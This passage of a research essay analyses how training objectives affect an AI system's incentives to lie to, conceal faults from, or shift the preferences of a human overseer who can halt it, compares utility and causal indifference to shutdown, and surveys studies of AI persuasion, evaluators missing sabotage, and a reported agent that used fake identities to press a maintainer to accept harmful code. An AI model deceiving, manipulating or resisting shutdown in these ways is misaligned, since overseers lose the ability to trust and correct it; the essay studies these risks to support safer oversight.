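An ordinary agent barges and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected return, which subtracts 11 for barging to represent something the designers care about but left out of the reward. The ordinary agent's corrected return is −1. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed baseline scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1 with or without the correction.

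If the agent instead has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues regard this responsiveness as an advantage in many cases. It is more worrying with a human overseer, because a system that wouldn't try to make her careless about faults might still exploit carelessness that arose for another reason.

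The second experiment uses an existing simulation of content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Recommenders earn a reward of 1 for each click. Clicking makes users more likely to return, and seeing a topic makes them more interested in it. The best recommenders periodically replace the worst, which favours those that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service.

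Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The baselines added less than 15% to the training time. An older method that moves recommenders between groups of users also reduced drift at first, but eventually increased it because it made the recommenders more accurate.

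None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. The path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to change its users, but in this setting accurate recommendations change them even without that incentive.

### The system has no reason to inform the overseer either

In the running example, a report affects the reward through the overseer's belief whether the report is true or false. Training that ignores this path therefore removes the system's incentive to inform her along with its incentive to lie. If its reports carry no information and she knows it, she halts and gets 0, compared with 8 from honest reports. Even without an incentive to lie, the system might happen to report "sound" every time, and an overseer who believed it would lose 12 per round.

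Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found that this kind of training both succeeded and failed in small games. It succeeded in the war game, in which a weak signaller can pretend to be strong. When training ignored the signaller's influence on the target, only its direct reward for acting according to its true strength mattered, so it learned to act honestly.

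In the other game, a signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a player, who then bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but in a random 10% of games it gains more if the player bets on a particular wrong number. The player does best to trust the messages, since they are usually true. An unrestricted signaller learned to lie in those 10% of games. A signaller with a path-specific objective learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the bet.

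The running example resembles this second game. Designers could make it more like the war game by adding a small direct reward for accurate reports. The system would then have a reason to tell the truth and no opposing incentive to outweigh it. But someone has to establish which reports are accurate. If that person relies on what the system tells them, the reward again depends on a belief the system can influence.

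Sahbane and colleagues prefer shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a higher-reward one only if a check finds no deception in it. This produced the best honest policy in both games, and in the running example it could preserve honest reports and their value of 8. However, the check covers every possible situation, which may be infeasible outside small games, and it assumes that the other player's policy is fixed. Shielding also depends on a definition of deception, whereas the path-specific objective needs only a list of what the system should not try to control.

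### Making the system indifferent to a shutdown request

Where the path is cut determines which kinds of manipulation lose their reward. The following table shows whether each kind still earns reward for a system that benefits from running.

| System | Cut at her beliefs about faults | Cut at her valuation of faults | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing | yes | yes | no |
| Lying | no | yes | no |
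| Selectively silent | no | yes | no |
| Preference-shifting | yes | no | no |
| Costly-halt | yes | yes | no |

Causal indifference, in the last column, cuts the path at the overseer's shutdown request. It improves on an older method, utility indifference, which gives the system extra reward to make up for being shut down. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for running and 0 when halted. Utility indifference adds 1 to its reward after a shutdown request, so it gets 1 either way. The system then gains nothing by raising its probability of continuing from 0.8 to 1.

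In general, the compensation is

E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0],

where R_N is the normal reward, R_S is the reward for shutting down, and H is 1 if the overseer lets the system continue. With this payment, the system's expected total equals E[R_N | H = 1], its average reward in the rounds that continue. As Carey and Everitt put it, the system acts before the decision as if no shutdown request could come.

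But this average can still depend on which rounds the overseer lets continue. Suppose the system gets 2 in a faulty round and 1 in a sound one, and the overseer believes its reports. If it reports honestly, only sound rounds continue, and the average is 1. If it always reports "sound", every round continues, and the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If it always reports the opposite of the truth, only faulty rounds continue, and the average is 2, so the compensation rewards the worst possible reports.

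Causal indifference avoids this by setting the request directly instead of looking at the rounds in which it happens to occur. The system maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The first term is now 1.2 whatever the system reports. The second term makes the system prepare for a shutdown, which utility indifference does not do. If R_S is −k whenever the system keeps running after a request, a system that conceals which switch works loses k/2 on average, because half of her presses fail. With a large enough k, it would do better to show her the working switch. For the same reason, it would avoid creating other systems that ignore shutdown requests.

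Carey and Everitt prove that each method can produce a system that the overseer controls, but only on strong assumptions.

- For utility indifference, they assume that a system that ignores the possibility of shutdown will leave the overseer vigilant and will still be able to obey. They also assume that both instructions are possible under every policy, and that halting does the overseer no harm on average. Even then, the guarantee covers only the requests that she actually makes.
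- For causal indifference, they assume that some obedient policy exists, and that for large enough k the best policies keep the overseer vigilant and make halting harmless on average. The guarantee then covers requests she might have made as well.

Both proofs thus assume vigilance instead of deriving it from indifference. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the human brings the system a small reward, separate from any effect on the shutdown request. Under both methods, the system manipulates. The human sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want, and ends up with −1/4 on average, compared with 0 if the system were off. Similarly, if customers liked cheerful reports and rewarded the system for them, it might always report "sound" even though it was indifferent to being halted.

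### Harm without intent

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. If a state is not stable, removing the system's incentive to control it doesn't make the system safe.

The costly-halt system can make halting harmful without intending to, because an organisation may come to depend on its good work. Training that ignores the overseer's decision doesn't prevent this, so the specification still needs its separate condition that halting be harmless.

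An example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is hard. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. They also offer a possible counterexample, in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

Penalising a system for any change in people's preferences would also cover unintended effects. Ward, Everitt and colleagues object in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that such a penalty gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests. For example, the system might keep an overseer from reading an accident report that would make her stricter. A path-specific objective doesn't create this incentive, but it also does nothing to prevent echo chambers.

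### Effects that no experiment can measure

Even a designer who has chosen a default may be unable to calculate the score. Suppose the system decides on Monday how many customer accounts to manage. On Tuesday, that number affects both the system's revenue, which should count towards its score, and the overseer's reluctance to halt the system, which should not.

If the system takes on 500 accounts and the default was 100, the score must combine the revenue from 500 accounts with the attitude the overseer would have had after 100. No experiment can give the system both numbers of accounts in the same week. Farquhar and colleagues point out that path-specific effects lasting more than one step are therefore not identifiable from experiments. A simulator can replay the week with the same random events for each number and combine the results, but the score is then only as accurate as the simulator.

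The designers also need a causal diagram that includes every important route to the delicate state, and a way to observe that state. If they leave out the route through the number of accounts, the system may keep an incentive that their diagram doesn't show.

### Whether a language model has the objective used to train it

Language models often learn from human ratings. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that these ratings are only a proxy for helpful conversation, and that models learn to exploit proxies. A rater reads an answer before scoring it, so the diagram contains a path from the answer through the rater's beliefs to the reward. Ward and colleagues give the example of a summary that misses key points but sounds credible and gets a good rating.

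They also consider giving the rater an AI adviser, or tools that interpret the model's internal workings. Either may make deception harder, but the model can still get a higher rating by influencing the rater, and it now also has an incentive to fool the adviser or the tool.

Cutting the path at the rater's beliefs would remove the incentive, but the model could then learn nothing from the ratings. Cutting it at the rater's preferences is more practical. *Agent Incentives* proposes learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it and using it to provide the reward, which Farquhar and colleagues classify as a fixed baseline. The system then gains nothing by changing what the person wants. But if the frozen model was built from the ratings of people who were misled by credible summaries, it will reward such summaries too.

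The trained model may also not have the objective its designers used. The theorems describe a system that is optimal for that objective, but training only reinforces behaviour that scores well on it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a small grid of choices and simulated users, and Sahbane and colleagues used two one-step games, so neither experiment shows whether language models would learn the objective.

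*The Point of No Return* (2026) studies four reasoning language models in five environments where deception results from strategic incentives instead of instructions. It repeatedly samples continuations from different points in a model's written reasoning and measures how often they end in deception. Sharp changes in this rate show where the model commits to deceiving. The same measurement could show whether training with a path-specific objective makes such commitments rarer.

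It would be harder to show that a model has no objective of its own that deception would serve. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's preference for deceptive answers depended on what the recipient knew, which character the model played and which objectives its prompt contained. But playing a profit-maximising character made the model conceal more even when concealment worked against the character's stated objective, and the experiments could not identify a deceptive objective of the model's own. For now, a specifier can check that the training objective gives no credit for influence over the overseer, but has to test separately whether the trained model still seeks that influence.

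## How far AI systems have been measured to shift human decisions

If a trained system still seeks influence over the overseer, the damage depends on how often it succeeds. The running example has so far assumed either that she believes every report or that she sees through all the worthless ones, and real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose she believes a report of "sound" with probability q and otherwise halts. The lying system sends that report in every round, so its average value to her is

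q × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100) = −12q,

and a share q of its faults gets past her. The honest system sends the report only in sound rounds and is worth 0.8 × 10 × q = 8q, so distrust has a price too. If she can't tell the two kinds of system apart, and a share h of the systems she oversees is honest, the average is q(20h − 12). Believing reports then pays only if more than 60% of the systems are honest.

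### How often people accept false advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring q. In the first of its four experiments, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. For each participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the participant learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question the participant had been unsure of, the model always argued against the participant's own answer.

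After four conversations in which the model was right, 95% of participants adopted its answer in the fifth, compared with 80% after a mixed record and 61% after four wrong answers. These are high estimates of how often a model would sway an overseer who halts by default, because participants were so unsure about the last question that roughly 40% would have switched by chance. Still, most of the group whose model had always been wrong adopted its fifth answer, despite rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

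Feedback made a large difference. Jones and colleagues report how often people followed consistently helpful and consistently unhelpful models, with and without feedback on the right answers. Using their figures as values of q gives the following results.

| Feedback | Followed helpful model | Honest system, 8q | Followed unhelpful model | Lying system, −12q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 67% | 5.4 | 21% | −2.5 |
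| no | 38% | 3.0 | 48% | −5.8 |

The overseer in the running example belongs in the bottom row, because she learns of the damage from a fault too late for it to help with later decisions. Auditing some rounds promptly would move her towards the top row. But feedback protects her only against a system with a bad record. In the first experiment, 96% of participants accepted a false answer from a model that had been right four times. At this rate, a system that reported honestly until one important fault and then lied about it would cause her an average loss of 96.

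Using the same q for true and false reports assumes that both are equally convincing. In the final conversations of the first experiment, participants accepted 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Across the experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their position. The lying system would break even only if the overseer believed a report of "sound" 2.5 times as often when it was true as when it was false.

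Participants were also poor at working out why the model was wrong. Those who had the always-wrong model rated the explanation "it made errors" 5.7 out of 7 and "someone instructed it to mislead" nearly the same, at 5.9. An overseer who catches a false report may therefore blame a broken fault detector when the system is lying.

### Conversations about politics and charity

Most large studies measure opinions rather than decisions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in an experiment in which one of 19 language models tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model,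 prompt and training would move people 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

A ten-point shift would be nearly enough to change the overseer's decision. With no information she puts the probability of a fault at 20%, and she continues once it falls to about 9%. If her estimate moved as easily as a political opinion, which nobody has established, one conversation could be enough to make her continue.

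The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. A prompt to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Fact checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A system trained only to be convincing might therefore violate the belief accuracy invariant even if its training never specifically rewarded falsehood.

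Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions on UK policies by 13.9 points relative to the control group. Debaters of world championship standard shifted opinions by 6.0 points less than the AI. After debaters from this group had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at key moments, they still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less. In the third experiment, professional canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI.

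The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. When an AI had to roughly match the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A specification could therefore limit how much a system may write to its overseers before a decision. It can't rely on the overseers to filter out false claims, because participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

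Two results are closer to decisions. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

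Both effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new donation. The preference-shifting system, however, works through many conversations, and it is not known whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. An organisation that records its overseers' valuations could at least avoid recording them just after the overseers have talked with the system.

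### Evaluators who approve the wrong thing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, concludes that hiding objectives or capabilities can earn a model more reward under many training methods, and that models may learn to appear aligned instead of being aligned. In newer experiments, such as those of Jones and colleagues, researchers tell a model to mislead people and measure how often it succeeds.

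Evaluators miss many faults even when no AI is trying to influence them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into scientific manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. If the overseer had to find faults herself at that rate, and continued whenever she found none, she would lose between 5.3 and 7 per round, whereas she would lose nothing by always halting. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people audited research projects with AI assistance and did little better than chance at identifying the ones a human expert had deliberately corrupted.

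In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described an AI agent's attempt to influence a real approval decision, which Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) recount in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*. During a test of its hacking abilities, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used fake online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and the maintainer refused.

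A single refusal is weak evidence about q, because even a tactic that works 95% of the time will sometimes fail. The case is better evidence that a system may try to persuade a gatekeeper on its own initiative. An experiment that instructs the model to persuade can't establish this.

### Tests by developers and institutes

Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants made choices about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In a second, it had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one option, so the comparison measures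 what a conversation adds to biased information.

The model used manipulative tactics when prompted to, and it changed participants' beliefs and their behaviour in tasks that included committing money. Results differed between subjects and between countries, so an organisation can't safely use a value of q from another setting. The number of manipulative tactics the model used didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting them in a system's messages can't replace measuring the overseers' decisions.

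Other tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), GPT-4o attempted persuasion in nearly every conversation about undermining human control, but the listener was another language model. After the maintainer incident, the AI Security Institute built a test with simulated internet access. Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, showed a similar tendency to deceive in that test.

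Researchers have so far only estimated how much AI systems can shift the decisions of the people who control them. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a misaligned AI would raise the probability that someone makes a decision that weakens control, in scenarios such as a security analyst suppressing alerts. The average answers were around 20 to 30 percentage points, but the researchers disagreed widely. If q took these values, the lying system's value would be between −2.4 and −3.6.

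### Overseers and systems that nobody has measured

None of these experiments asked people to decide whether to halt an AI system, and no model tried to keep itself running. Researchers assigned the positions the models argued for. A system with a stake in the decision might try to persuade people only when they were likely to halt it, and an average over assigned conversations would not show this.

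Most participants were also students or online survey volunteers, not trained overseers. Professional overseers may know their system's weaknesses and have a duty to check its reports. The poor results of reviewers and auditors are a reason not to assume a low q for professional overseers, but the reviewers and auditors were looking for errors in documents, with no AI arguing back.

The studies also do not cover long relationships. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study had five short conversations with the model, whereas an overseer might work with the same system for years. Over that time she could come to trust it more, or she could learn to recognise its mistakes.

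Experiments on individuals also don't show how much more likely a system is to convince one overseer if it has convinced another. Suppose either of two overseers can halt the system, and each believes the system's false claim of "sound" with probability 0.48. If their judgements are independent, both believe it with probability 0.23 and the lying system is worth −2.8. If whatever convinces one also convinces the other, the second overseer adds no protection and the value stays at −5.8.

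Selective silence has received much less attention than false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that all test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. An overseer who reasons correctly stops accepting silence once a system hides more than 40% of its faults. How much more a system could hide from a real person depends on how people interpret silence, which cannot be inferred from a value of q for false reports.

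An organisation could measure q with its own overseers. Levy and colleagues propose comparing people's decisions when an AI argues for the right answer with their decisions when it argues for a wrong one. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a possible safeguard, in which a second AI privately advises a person who is talking to a persuasive AI before making a choice. If that choice were whether to halt a system, the experiment would measure q directly, with and without the adviser. Until an organisation has run such a test, it can assume the worst case, q = 1, in which the lying system makes the overseer lose the full 12 per round.
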